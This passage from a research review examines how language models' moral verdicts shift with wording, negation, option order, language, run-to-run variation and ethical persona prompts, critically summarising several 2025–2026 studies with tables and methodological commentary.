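| Small open (4) | 24% | 77% | 31% | 100% |

The small open models were versions of Llama, Gemma, Granite and Phi with 1 to 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model has. Their 77% mostly reflects a tendency to disagree rather than support for robbery and similar acts. They rejected proposals worded with "should" 76% of the time and those worded with "should not" 77% of the time, much like the models that answered no to both of Lee and colleagues' paired questions. The Chinese models agreed with both proposals slightly too often.

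Agreement between pairs of models fell from 73% under "should" to 59% under "should not", although the cases were the same. The small models may account for much of the drop, because 48 of the 120 possible pairs match one of them with a model from another group. Agreement was 69% for the "even if" version and 63% for its negative counterpart.

Elkins and Chun warn against reading the two longer proposals as a test of negation, because these also make the goal prominent, add a condition and change what "should" applies to. A person might reject the last proposal because they can't accept that a father should not save his daughter, and still oppose the robbery. The 100% figure therefore can't show that small models ignore the word "not".

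Human coding also lowers the endorsement rates. Two annotators read a sample of 198 responses, including the explanations. The scoring rule had counted 102 of these as endorsements, but 39 were not endorsements, and in 25 of those 39 the model opposed the act. They also found 26 responses whose reasons contradicted the model's own decision, 21 of them from the small open models. The format required the decision before the reasons, so a model that doesn't reason first had to give its decision before working through the case.

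Random sampling doesn't explain these shifts. When Elkins and Chun reran seven models at temperature zero, the effect of framing grew. The size of the increase is hard to interpret because at temperature zero a model gives its most likely answer every time, even if that answer is only slightly more likely than the others. Reasoning reduced the effect. Grok 4.1's endorsement rate varied by up to 47 percentage points between framings without reasoning and by up to 20 with it.

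Asking both the "should" and the "should not" version of a question reveals inconsistent answers. Reporting how often a model's two answers are consistent is more informative than averaging them, because the small models would average about 50% and look undecided.

### The order and labels of the options

A choice between two options adds another source of error, because a model may favour whichever comes first or has a particular label. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested this with scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and either of two groups will die. The models were older and mostly small. The table shows how often each one changed its choice after an edit that left the dilemma the same:

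| Edit | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Swapping the two groups' places | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| Adding double bars around the cases | 25% | 12% | 28% | 11% |

Mistral changed only 10% of its choices when the labels were swapped but the groups stayed in place. Oh and Demberg describe this as a preference for a label, but a preference for a position better fits the results of swapping the labels and swapping the groups. A model that usually picks the second option will choose the same group after the labels are swapped, but the other group after the groups trade places.

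Only 12.6% of the choices by Llama 3.1 70B were the same under all 16 prompts, and the smaller models were far less consistent. This is a strict test, because a model with an 88% chance of making its usual choice each time would give 16 matching answers only about 13% of the time. Oh and Demberg used a temperature of 0.6 and did not measure how often answers changed when the original prompt was run twice, so their figures combine the effect of format with run-to-run variation. That variation is unlikely to explain Mistral's 78%, but it could explain much of the 11% for Llama 3.1 70B.

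A bias towards one answer position can look like a set of values. Oh and Demberg found that an earlier experiment by Takemoto had distributed the groups unevenly between the options, so a model that always picked "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer saving larger groups, pets over humans, and the old over the young. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some models showed almost no preference on several of these dimensions.

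Showing each pair of options equally often in both orders removes order bias from the averages. Individual verdicts can still be unreliable, because a model that always picks the first option answers without regard to the case. Easy cases help to identify such models. When one option killed people and the other spared them, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with numbered cases and 94% with lettered ones. Llama 2 7B chose correctly 90% of the time with numbers but only 51% with letters, which is close to chance.

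Oh and Demberg also tried to stop models from replying "I cannot choose" by telling them never to start a response with "I". With this instruction, Llama 2 7B changed 87% of its valid choices, and it always picked "(B)" when the options were lettered. Persona prompts that forbid refusals, such as those of Lee and colleagues, may turn some refusals into equally arbitrary verdicts. Current models probably respond less crudely, but a researcher can check by running the same cases with and without a "cannot say" option.

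### Verdicts in six languages

Translating a case can change the verdict too. The current version of *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests 13 open models on the same moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. On questions that people originally wrote in English, the models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish verdicts 18% of the time, from their Russian verdicts 20% of the time and from their Chinese verdicts 21% of the time. A second run in English would show how much of this is ordinary variation between runs.

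Poor translation could also produce such differences. To rule it out, Farid and colleagues used 194 questions per language that native speakers had written and judged. They scored how well the models matched the local majority on a scale from 0 to 1 (the weighted F1 score):

| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

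The models still scored higher in English, so translation can't be the main reason for the gap. But a low score doesn't show that a model holds different values in that language. The models may have misread the Hindi cases or defaulted to one answer. If the two possible answers were equally common, a model that always gave the same one would score 0.33, almost exactly the Hindi result.

Weaker evidence suggests that the style of moral argument also changes between languages. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label the explanations of one model, Qwen 3.5 27B. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common kind in five languages, but duty-based reasoning was the most common in Hindi. A human expert checked 40 of these explanations, all in English or Hindi, and found the labels reasonably accurate.

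Anyone comparing models should therefore prompt them all in the same language. Testing a persona for use in another language requires cases that native speakers have written or checked, including some easy ones to show whether the model understands the task.

### Chance and changes over time

Answers vary from run to run even when the wording, order and language are fixed. Himmelreich ran each version 100 times, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to 10 points. If two models each answer yes about half the time, a gap of up to 14 points between them could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs each, that limit falls to about 4 points.

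More runs won't help if the system changes between tests. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley prompt 30% of the time. Nine days later, the same version with the same prompt and settings answered yes 14% of the time. If the true rate had still been 30%, fewer than one in 1,000 samples of 100 answers would have contained so few yeses. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. OpenAI's responses include a code that identifies the configuration behind them, but he didn't record it.

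A researcher who tests Model A one week and Model B the next could easily mistake such a change for a moral difference. Alternating between the models, repeating the test on several dates and saving the configuration code reduce that risk. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the risk, and Elkins and Chun note that models accessed through a company's servers can vary even at that setting.

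### What carries over to ethical personas

Himmelreich, Elkins and Chun, and Oh and Demberg did not use ethical personas. Farid and colleagues came closer. Some of their prompts named an ethical framework, and their Hindi prompt for utilitarian questions told the model that it was an expert in utilitarian ethics. But those questions, taken from the ETHICS benchmark, ask which scenario is more pleasant, which leaves little room for the role to affect the answer. Farid and colleagues also didn't measure the role's effect.

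These effects may differ in size under persona prompts. A persona gives the model a rule, which could make its answers less sensitive to wording. A model speaking for a character may refuse less often, or more often, as Gemini did in Philosophy Bench under both kinds of moral prompt. Nokhiz and colleagues found contradictions under a single named framework, which suggests that a persona does not eliminate inconsistency, at least in small models.

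The controls also work with persona prompts because they don't depend on the persona. In Joel's case, both models could receive the care-ethics persona and respond to "Mira should tell the owner" and "Mira should not tell the owner". For each statement, half the runs could list "agree" first and the other half "disagree" first, always with "cannot say" as a third option. Running each of these four versions 50 times would give 200 answers per model. If Model A supports telling the owner in all four versions and Model B opposes it in all four, neither negation nor the order of the options explains their disagreement.

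Model B might instead reject both proposals. That could reflect the habit of disagreeing that Elkins and Chun found in small models, or a considered view that care ethics allows Mira to do either. Only one of their 198 coded responses took the view that either choice was allowed, but a persona whose framework leaves such choices open might take it more often. As with Hursthouse's two women, it would help to ask Model B whether either choice would be wrong. A control case in which one option is plainly wrong would then show whether it says no to everything.

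## Results when the framework is fixed and when the model is fixed

Virtue ethics allows two good people to choose differently, and care ethicists disagree about whose needs come first. If this openness causes models to disagree, they should do so more often under a virtue or care prompt than under a utilitarian or Kantian one. Researchers can test this by giving many models the same framework, counting how often their verdicts conflict, and repeating the count for the other frameworks. Giving a single model several frameworks instead measures how much the choice of framework changes its verdict.

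### Many models under one framework

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 27 dilemmas under ten framings, for a total of 3,780 answers. The dilemmas come from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online game that varies the trolley case in increasingly silly ways. The system prompt told each model that it was an ethics expert guided by a particular philosophy and must answer yes (pull the lever) or no and explain why. The default framing named no philosophy.

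| Framing | Yes-rate | Explanation contradicts answer | Highest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% | 30% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% | 32% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% | 36% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% | 44% |
| Default | 66% | 8% | 45% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% | 47% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% | 48% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% | 49% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% | 47% |
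| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% | 43% |

Ding and colleagues averaged the yes-rates over all models and dilemmas. The last column applies the earlier formula for total disagreement, 2p̄(1 − p̄), to those rates. The models would reach that level only if they split in the same proportion on every dilemma, and the true figure could be far lower. Under the virtue framing, for example, all the models might have said yes to the same 22 dilemmas and no to the other five, which would give a yes-rate of 81% with no disagreement. The averages therefore give only upper limits on disagreement, 32% under virtue ethics and 47% under deontology.

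One set of individual choices suggests how far actual disagreement may fall below the ceiling. The models answered yes 63% of the time, which would allow disagreement of up to 47%, but actual disagreement was about 20%, partly because the models were unanimous on 11 of the 27 dilemmas. Ding and colleagues don't state which framing produced these choices. The same breakdown for each framing would show which frameworks split the models most.

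The paper gives yes-rates by framing for a few single dilemmas. In one, the person at the lever can save five people by dying in their place. Every model said yes under the utilitarian framing, so there was no disagreement. Under deontology, 69% said yes, which makes total disagreement 43%. In another, the choice is between a cat and five lobsters. The yes-rate was 29% under utilitarianism and about 47% under virtue ethics, so disagreement was 41% and 50% respectively. The virtue framing split the models somewhat more than the utilitarian one on this dilemma, but a single dilemma is very little evidence.

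Each model answered each dilemma once under each framing, at its provider's default settings, so all these figures mix lasting differences between models with random variation in their answers. The framings may also have differed in length, since the appendix describes the utilitarian prompt as a one-sentence slogan and the virtue prompt as a set of rules.

The ten framings do not include care ethics. Family loyalty is the closest, but it is a poor substitute. Under that framing, 81% of the answers saved a best friend rather than five strangers, and 75% accepted a bribe, a choice few care ethicists would endorse.

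Deontology has the highest conflict rate in the table, at 14%. This is the share of individual responses in which the explanation contradicts the answer. Ding and colleagues suggest that models cited a rule against harming innocent people but, when the stakes were high, based their answers on the number of people affected. The rate does not measure disagreement between models, because all 14 could contradict themselves in this way and still give the same verdict.

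The paper describes its dilemmas unreliably, so its results deserve less weight. The list of dilemmas has the trolley heading for five sentient lobsters but never mentions the cat. The bribe is $1,000,000 in the list and 500,000 in the appendix. Another item has a trolley heading towards five sentient robots and ends with "What do you do?" without explaining what the lever would change. According to the results section, no model accepted the bribe except under egoism and family loyalty, but the appendix gives a 41% yes-rate under utilitarianism. The number of models is also uncertain. If 14 models answer once each, a yes-rate of 69% is impossible, because nine yeses make 64% and ten make 71%. Eleven yeses out of 16 would make 69%, and the paper's list of models has 16 entries if reasoning and non-reasoning versions are counted separately.

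It is therefore unclear which wordings the models received. If the dilemmas were missing an option, some of the models' disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the lever does.

### Advice styles and reasoning scores

In *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs*, Wu, Wang and Liu (2026) also gave the same personas to Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3. The Sage persona asks Socratic questions, and the Guardian offers emotional support based on care ethics and psychotherapy. The Rational persona combines utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, and the Virtuous persona follows Aristotle. Under each persona, every model discussed six dilemmas in three turns. One dilemma resembles Joel's case: a friend confesses to a serious non-violent offence and begs you to keep it secret.

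Human coders rated the advice from 1 to 7 on six qualities, such as how well it supported the user's autonomy and recognized their emotions. The paper includes a formula for the variance between models under each persona but publishes no values for it. It does publish these figures:

| Persona | Average rating | Balance | Kappa between two human coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sage | 5.95 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
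| Guardian | 5.92 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Rational | 4.02 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Virtuous | 5.64 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The balance score of 0.95 in the last row indicates that the Virtuous persona did about equally well on all six quality ratings. Balance is 1 minus the ratio of the ratings' standard deviation to their mean. A high score doesn't show that models agree most under a virtue persona, because five models could give equally well-rounded advice and recommend opposite actions. The kappas measure agreement between the two people who rated the conversations, not between models.

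Even the missing variances would show only whether the models were equally warm, challenging or neutral. But the last turn of each conversation asked the model what it would choose in the user's place, and Wu and colleagues could count the verdicts in those answers. With five models and six dilemmas, there would be at most 30 per persona, and some of the dilemmas, such as a successful professional's feeling that life has no meaning, don't offer two clear options. The Rational persona would still mix utilitarian and Kantian answers, so the counts could not show which theory splits models more.

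*MoReBench* (2025) scores how models reason about dilemmas. Specialists in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, weighted from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point, and a language model checks which criteria a response meets. A separate part of the benchmark has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories: Kantian deontology, Bentham's utilitarianism, Aristotelian virtue ethics, Scanlon's contractualism, and David Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from agreements between self-interested people. Care ethics is absent here too. The paper reports that models favour Benthamite and Kantian reasoning and suggests that common training methods may be the cause.

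A model's score under a framework doesn't measure whether it agrees with other models. Suppose four models with a virtue persona judge whether Priya may falsely tell her dying grandmother that the dog is fine. Responses earn credit for discussing honesty, compassion and what the lie would do to Priya's character. Two models discuss only compassion and answer yes, so they agree but score badly. The other two score well because they discuss all three points, but they weigh them differently and reach opposite verdicts.

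The benchmark was designed so that strong arguments for opposite conclusions would score about equally well. For 30 dilemmas in its main part, one group of experts wrote a strong argument for one conclusion and another group wrote a strong argument for the opposite one. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, with no statistically significant difference, so a good score reveals little about the verdict. Scores are also hard to compare between theories, because each theory has its own scenarios and criteria. If models score lower on virtue ethics than on Kantian deontology, the virtue scenarios may be harder, or the experts who wrote their criteria may have been stricter.

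### One model in five roles

While building their benchmark, OMIT, Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that does compare verdicts, but only within one model. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, played all five of their personas. They turned 657 of the 680 high-ambiguity dilemmas in MoralChoice, an earlier collection, into pairs of opposite questions, like those about Mira's message to the owner. Each persona answered both questions in every pair once, for a total of 6,570 answers.

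Lee and colleagues counted two personas as opposed only if each held a steady view of the outcome, with a yes to one question and a no to the other, and they favoured different outcomes. The 657 dilemmas fell into these groups:

| Result | Dilemmas | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All five personas gave the same pair of answers | 256 | 39% |
| At least two personas held steady, opposite views | 218 | 33% |
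| The personas differed, but no two held steady, opposite views | 183 | 28% |

Not all of the 256 unanimous dilemmas are cases of moral agreement, because the personas could all have answered no both times. In almost all of the 183 dilemmas in the last row, the personas that kept the same view agreed with each other, and the rest switched sides when the question changed.

In the 218 dilemmas with opposed personas, Lee and colleagues counted which frameworks clashed. A dilemma can appear in several rows:

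| Frameworks | Dilemmas with steady, opposite views |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism and deontology | 166 |
| Utilitarianism and care ethics | 128 |
| Utilitarianism and virtue ethics | 114 |
| Utilitarianism and contractualism | 84 |
| Deontology and care ethics | 75 |
| Virtue ethics and care ethics | 53 |
| Care ethics and contractualism | 48 |
| Deontology and contractualism | 46 |
| Deontology and virtue ethics | 30 |
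| Virtue ethics and contractualism | 12 |

If the personas had answered every question by tossing a coin, each pair of frameworks would have clashed on about 82 of the 657 dilemmas (one in eight). Utilitarianism and deontology clashed twice as often, and virtue ethics and contractualism hardly ever did, so the counts reflect more than random answers. The low counts are harder to interpret than the high ones because they have two possible explanations. Virtue ethics and contractualism may usually agree, or one of the two personas may often have given inconsistent answers, which would remove those dilemmas from the count.

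Models also showed more omission bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, on the 218 dilemmas. Eight models without personas answered no to both questions in 30% of these dilemmas on average, compared with 12% of a sample of the other dilemmas.

The experiment is good evidence that the framework in the prompt affects the verdict. With the same model, dilemma and answer format, changing the persona reversed a steady verdict in a third of the dilemmas. That share would presumably be lower for everyday cases, since Lee and colleagues started from dilemmas that people find ambiguous. GPT-4.1-mini also ran at temperature zero, which makes a slight preference look firm. Requiring consistent answers to two opposite questions removes some of these fragile verdicts, but perhaps not all.

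But the experiment used only one model, so it doesn't measure how much models disagree within a framework. GPT-4.1-mini's care ethicist opposed its utilitarian on 128 dilemmas. In another model, the care ethicist might side with the utilitarian on half of those dilemmas, or oppose it on a different 128. Some of the clashes could also reflect GPT-4.1-mini's own odd reading of care ethics.

Extending the experiment would be cheap. Lee and colleagues paid about $3 for 6,570 answers. Five models with ten repetitions would need 328,500 answers, which would cost about $150 at the same price and more for larger models. Researchers could then measure, for each framework separately, how often the models disagree and how much of that disagreement is due to chance. This would be the most direct way to answer the question about virtue and care prompts.

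### Training one model in several frameworks

Researchers can also train a model to follow a framework and then test it without a persona. An and Du (2026) did this in *MoralReason* with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba. They used dilemmas from MoralChoice to train one copy as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist and one as a virtue ethicist. Claude Sonnet 4 provided the correct answers by reasoning through each dilemma under each framework and choosing one of two actions.

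An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the three frameworks did not all favour the same action. They trained on 119 and tested on 50 others. During training, a copy earned three points for choosing its framework's action, lost one for choosing the other action, and could earn up to two more for using the framework's vocabulary. The test prompt did not name a framework, so any change had to come from training.

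To score a model, An and Du first calculated how often its choices matched each framework. If s is that share for one framework, its alignment score is

score = exp(s/τ) / (sum of exp(s/τ) over the three frameworks)

where τ is a constant that controls how much a small lead counts. The three scores always add up to 1.

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
|---|---|---|---|
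| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |
| Trained on virtue ethics | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |

The last row repeats the starting values because An and Du report each copy's best result, and the virtue copy never improved on its starting point. They attribute this to the model's initial bias towards virtue ethics, which left little for further training to improve.

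That explanation doesn't fit well with the fall in the virtue score during training, because a model that had already learned the framework should have stayed roughly level. The initial bias may also have been smaller than 0.586 suggests. Two shares can't differ by more than 1, so scores of 0.964 and 0.014 are possible only if 1/τ is at least 4.2. The initial lead of 0.586 over 0.207 then corresponds to a difference in shares of at most 25 percentage points, or about 12 of the 50 test dilemmas.

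The scoring method may have made virtue ethics look harder to learn than it was. In every test dilemma, two frameworks favour one action and the third favours the other. If the utilitarian choice were the odd one out in 80% of the dilemmas and the deontological choice in the other 20%, a model that always made the virtuous choice would also match deontology 80% of the time. With τ = 0.2, its virtue score would be only 0.72. A model that always made the utilitarian choice would score 0.98 for utilitarianism, even though both models follow their framework perfectly. Such an overlap would also help explain why the deontological copy scored lower than the utilitarian one. An and Du could check this by reporting the plain percentage of correct choices.

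Another possibility is that virtue ethics does not settle many of these dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 had to choose an action anyway, so its choices may have followed its own leanings or slight differences in wording. A small model would have trouble finding a pattern in 119 such answers. If so, other models and human virtue ethicists would often disagree with Claude's answers, and Claude might change some of them when asked again. An and Du did not test this.

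The training may also have been unstable, since the deontological score peaked halfway through and then declined. Choosing the best result on the test dilemmas favours any copy whose score happens to rise temporarily. An and Du describe only one training run per framework.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, used a less direct way to train Mistral 7B, an older open model, on ethical principles. They wrote four short statements of principle, or constitutions: one consequentialist, one deontological, one virtue-ethical, and one for an AI that defers to humans. Another model used each constitution to criticize and rewrite answers to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time of day to rob a shop. They then trained Mistral on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

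After training, the models read 360 statements about ethics and answered whether they would say such a thing. Training with the consequentialist constitution made Mistral agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and the deontological constitution had the opposite effect. This also happened when all 500 rewritten answers concerned a single kind of request, either harassment or illegal acts, so the models had learned something general about a theory from refusing to help with one type of wrongdoing.

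Training on the virtue constitution produced the expected profile, but Mistral already tended to agree with virtue statements, so Del Pinal and colleagues don't consider this a good test of whether training changed the model's leaning. Training could outweigh that initial tendency, since Mistral agreed most with utilitarian statements after being trained on consequentialist answers to a broad range of requests.

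The early agreement with virtue ethics may come more from the statements than from the model. One of them is about striving to develop virtues such as honesty, courage and compassion. A Kantian can agree with it, and so can a utilitarian, because honest and compassionate people usually make others better off. By contrast, one of the statements used to detect utilitarians is that people should follow moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm, and many people would reject that. As with the ETHICS benchmark, agreeing that virtues are good does not make someone a virtue ethicist. A more demanding statement would be that an act is right *because* a virtuous person would characteristically do it.

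A general habit of agreeing is a less likely explanation. For about half of each theory's statements, the answer that fits the theory is to disagree, so a model that agreed with everything would not get a high score. Mistral may instead have learned from text that contains a lot of talk about good character, or its earlier training as a helpful assistant may have encouraged such talk.

Qwen and Mistral seemed to favour virtue ethics, while *MoReBench* found a preference for utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, and Madur's five models mostly labelled their reasoning utilitarian or deontological. These results need not conflict, because An and Du measured choices against Claude's answers, Del Pinal and colleagues measured agreement with general statements, and the other two studies examined reasoning. A model can agree with general statements in favour of compassion, explain its decisions in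 terms of consequences, and choose the action that Claude's answer identifies as virtuous. So a virtue leaning in one of these studies is a poor predictor of whether models will agree when they are given a virtue persona and asked to decide a case.

### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguous rules

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing whether unclear moral instructions make models disagree, although they studied OpenAI's specification for its models rather than an ethical theory. The five OpenAI models all broke the specification far more often where they disagreed most with each other. How much we can conclude about ambiguity from this result depends on the study's design.

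The researchers began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user has a board meeting in 30 minutes and needs a paragraph stating, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. An assistant can do exactly what the user wants or protect the business from a false promise. In other versions of each request, the user was more insistent on one of the two values.

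Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by having Claude Opus 4 write a scale for each request, from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and place every model's answer on it. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' ratings, using whichever of the two values gives the larger result. They treated a score of 1.5 or more as high. With two models, that means ratings at least three points apart, such as 5 and 2. Each model contributes only one rating, so the score includes run-to-run variation.

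Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then read the specification and decided by majority whether the answers from the five OpenAI models complied. An answer failed if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. For samples of 1,000 requests, the results were:

| | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
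| All five answers pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five answers fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize the last row. If five models give very different answers and the rules are clear, at least one answer should be acceptable, so when all five fail, the most likely cause is the specification. The increase in such cases from 1.1% to 5.1% is more informative than the rise in mixed results. A wider range of answers makes it more likely that at least one will fail, but it should make it less likely that all of them will.

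The top row is more relevant to framework ambiguity. In 17.9% of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed, the judges accepted all five answers even though they differed widely. The specification allowed several courses of action, and the models chose different ones. Hursthouse's example of two women who make opposite choices about life support and both act rightly would belong in this row.

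Most of the disputed requests are in the middle row, where some answers passed and others failed. This suggests that the rules were usually clear enough and that some models didn't follow them, though the judges often read the same rules differently, and another panel might have moved many of these requests into one of the other rows. The results also depend heavily on how strict the judging is. Among the most disputed requests, the share that all five models failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer.

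The link between disagreement and unclear rules is also only a correlation. Some requests may be difficult for reasons that have little to do with the specification, and that difficulty alone could make models both disagree and fail. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether clarifying the disputed principles would make the models converge.

The percentages don't apply to ethical theories. The requests are for help with tasks, while a persona has to give a verdict, and all five OpenAI models come from one company with its own training methods. OpenAI can also settle a conflict between two of its principles by rewriting one, but nobody has that authority over virtue ethics, and a virtue ethicist may regard the room for different choices as a merit of the theory.

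The method carries over, and it could extend the earlier test with expert philosophers. Virtue ethicists would read answers from two models that consistently give opposite judgements under the same virtue persona, without knowing which model wrote which. They might accept both answers, only one, or neither. Rejecting both would suggest that the persona prompt misstates the theory. Repeating this with Kantian, utilitarian and care personas would show how much each theory leaves undecided and how often models depart from it.

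## Whether the reasons follow the framework

A count of verdicts can hide a disagreement between models or make one look deeper than it is. Suppose two models receive the same virtue persona and judge whether Mira should tell the owner that Joel took the money. Their verdicts and reasons can combine in four ways:

| | Same reasons | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | Both answer yes, because keeping quiet would be dishonest | Both answer yes, one because silence would be dishonest and the other because reporting will save the shop money |
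| Different verdicts | Both see honesty pulling against loyalty, and one answers yes while the other answers no | One answers yes because silence would be dishonest, and the other answers no because reporting a friend would be disloyal |

If two models give the same verdict for the same reasons, there is no disagreement to explain, though they may agree because of similar training rather than because the framework is clear.

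Models that reach the same verdict for different reasons may disagree on the next case. If the owner is about to retire and will never miss the sixty pounds, the model that reasoned from honesty should still answer yes, but the one that reasoned from the shop's finances may switch to no. The second model's reasoning was consequentialist from the start, so it was not following the persona, and counting verdicts would not have shown this.

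If the models' reasons match but their judgements differ, the disagreement probably comes from ambiguity in the framework, though it could also be chance. A short virtue persona doesn't rank honesty and loyalty, so each model may fall back on its default leaning.

If the models differ in both answer and reason, the explanation depends on whether each reason belongs to the framework. Honesty and loyalty are both virtues, so the split in the table again suggests ambiguity, and both models may have applied virtue ethics competently. If the second model had answered no because Joel's dismissal would cause more unhappiness than the theft, low steerability would be the better explanation.

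### Agreement on verdicts and on their grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) measured agreement in both verdicts and reasons. The study collected these from people and seven models on 500 items from the ETHICS benchmark, 100 from each of its five sections. Three people judged each item. Three of the models were commercial (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) and four were smaller open models.

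For some items, the judges could pick several of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness and promise-keeping. The researchers scored these choices by dividing the number of principles that both judges picked by the number that at least one of them picked. If one judge picks harm and respect and another picks harm and justice, the overlap is one third. For the other entries in this table, the score is the share of items on which two judges agree:

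| | People with each other | Commercial models with each other | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all sections | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.79–0.89 |
| Reason, justice | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Main reason, deontology | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Principles, everyday morality | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles, deontology | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The range in the top row compares each model with the human majority, while the figures below it compare individual judges with each other. Commercial models agreed on 91% of verdicts, but on the deontology items they shared fewer than half of the principles they picked. Some of that gap comes from the format, since two judges have more ways to differ over ten principles than over two verdicts. Variation between runs may also explain some of it.

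The commercial models still shared more of their reasons with each other than people did. People's reasons overlapped only slightly more with each other's than with the models' (0.42 against 0.35 for everyday morality), so the low overlap between people and models is limited evidence that they reason differently. The kinds of reasons they preferred are stronger evidence.

The difference was clearest in the deontology section, where each item pairs a duty with an excuse. In one, someone is asked about paying cash at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty, while the models called it morally wrong. Across the section, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), and the commercial models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). People also cited promise-keeping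 more than any other principle, whereas models put more weight on harm, respect and justice.

Reasons like these can lead to different verdicts once the facts change. If the driver had borrowed the car with permission, a judge who objected only to the theft would have no reason left to reject the excuse, while a judge who thought the theft was irrelevant should still reject it.

Agreement on verdicts also varied by subject. The commercial models matched the human majority on 91% to 94% of the everyday items, 82% to 88% of the justice items and 84% to 86% of the virtue items. In one justice item, a seller claims to deserve a customer's recommendation for selling him a nice truck. All three people found this reasonable, the commercial models and the two Gemma models did not, and the two models from the Slovene GaMS family were more accepting. Gemma 12B matched people on only 50.5% of the utilitarian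 items, about the rate expected by chance. With 100 items per section, gaps of a few points are weak evidence of a real difference between models.

The models had no ethical persona, and the ETHICS sections don't test whether a model follows the theories they are named after. Machidon and colleagues also collected reasons for the utilitarian and virtue items but did not sort them into categories, so the results don't show whether models give the same reasons when they judge character.

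### The same view of a whistleblower, with different motives

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) studied judgements of character. In their scenario, a physician discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models, playing people of various ages and backgrounds, rated the physician's character and four possible motives on a six-point scale. The researchers compared these ratings with those from two human samples of 125 and 742 people.

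Most of the models reproduced the broad human pattern, in which reporting the fraud reflects better on the physician than silence. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when the physician reported it, for the smaller human sample and two of the models:

| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 |
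| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 |

People saw a whistleblower as more dutiful and somewhat more hostile than a silent colleague, but no more eager to help others. All five models rated the whistleblower as more eager to help. Reporting raised GPT-4o's and Gemini's ratings of the physician's character by almost the same amount, but Gemini's ratings for self-interest fell much further than GPT-4o's, and its ratings for hostility rose while GPT-4o's fell slightly.

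Suppose a virtue persona follows Slote in judging an act by the agent's actual motives. Two models given this persona could agree about a physician's character but disagree about the act, because the case doesn't state the physician's motives and each model has assumed different ones. Stating the motives in the case would test whether this explains the disagreement.

The experiment doesn't show that the models inferred a motive first and then judged the character. They produced all the ratings in one response, so either judgement could have influenced the other. Many ratings were also at the top of the scale. Gemini's ratings for duty did not vary when the physician reported the fraud to the hospital or the regulator, which makes it hard to tell how its ratings of motive relate to its ratings of character.

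### Keeping to one stance when the question changes

If a model really applies a framework, its reasons should stay within that framework when the same case is reworded. Nokhiz and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with 36 prompts, made up of four scenarios, each worded three ways for each of three frameworks. The prompts used the vocabulary of duties, outcomes or virtues but never named a framework, so the models received a hint about which framework to use rather than a persona.

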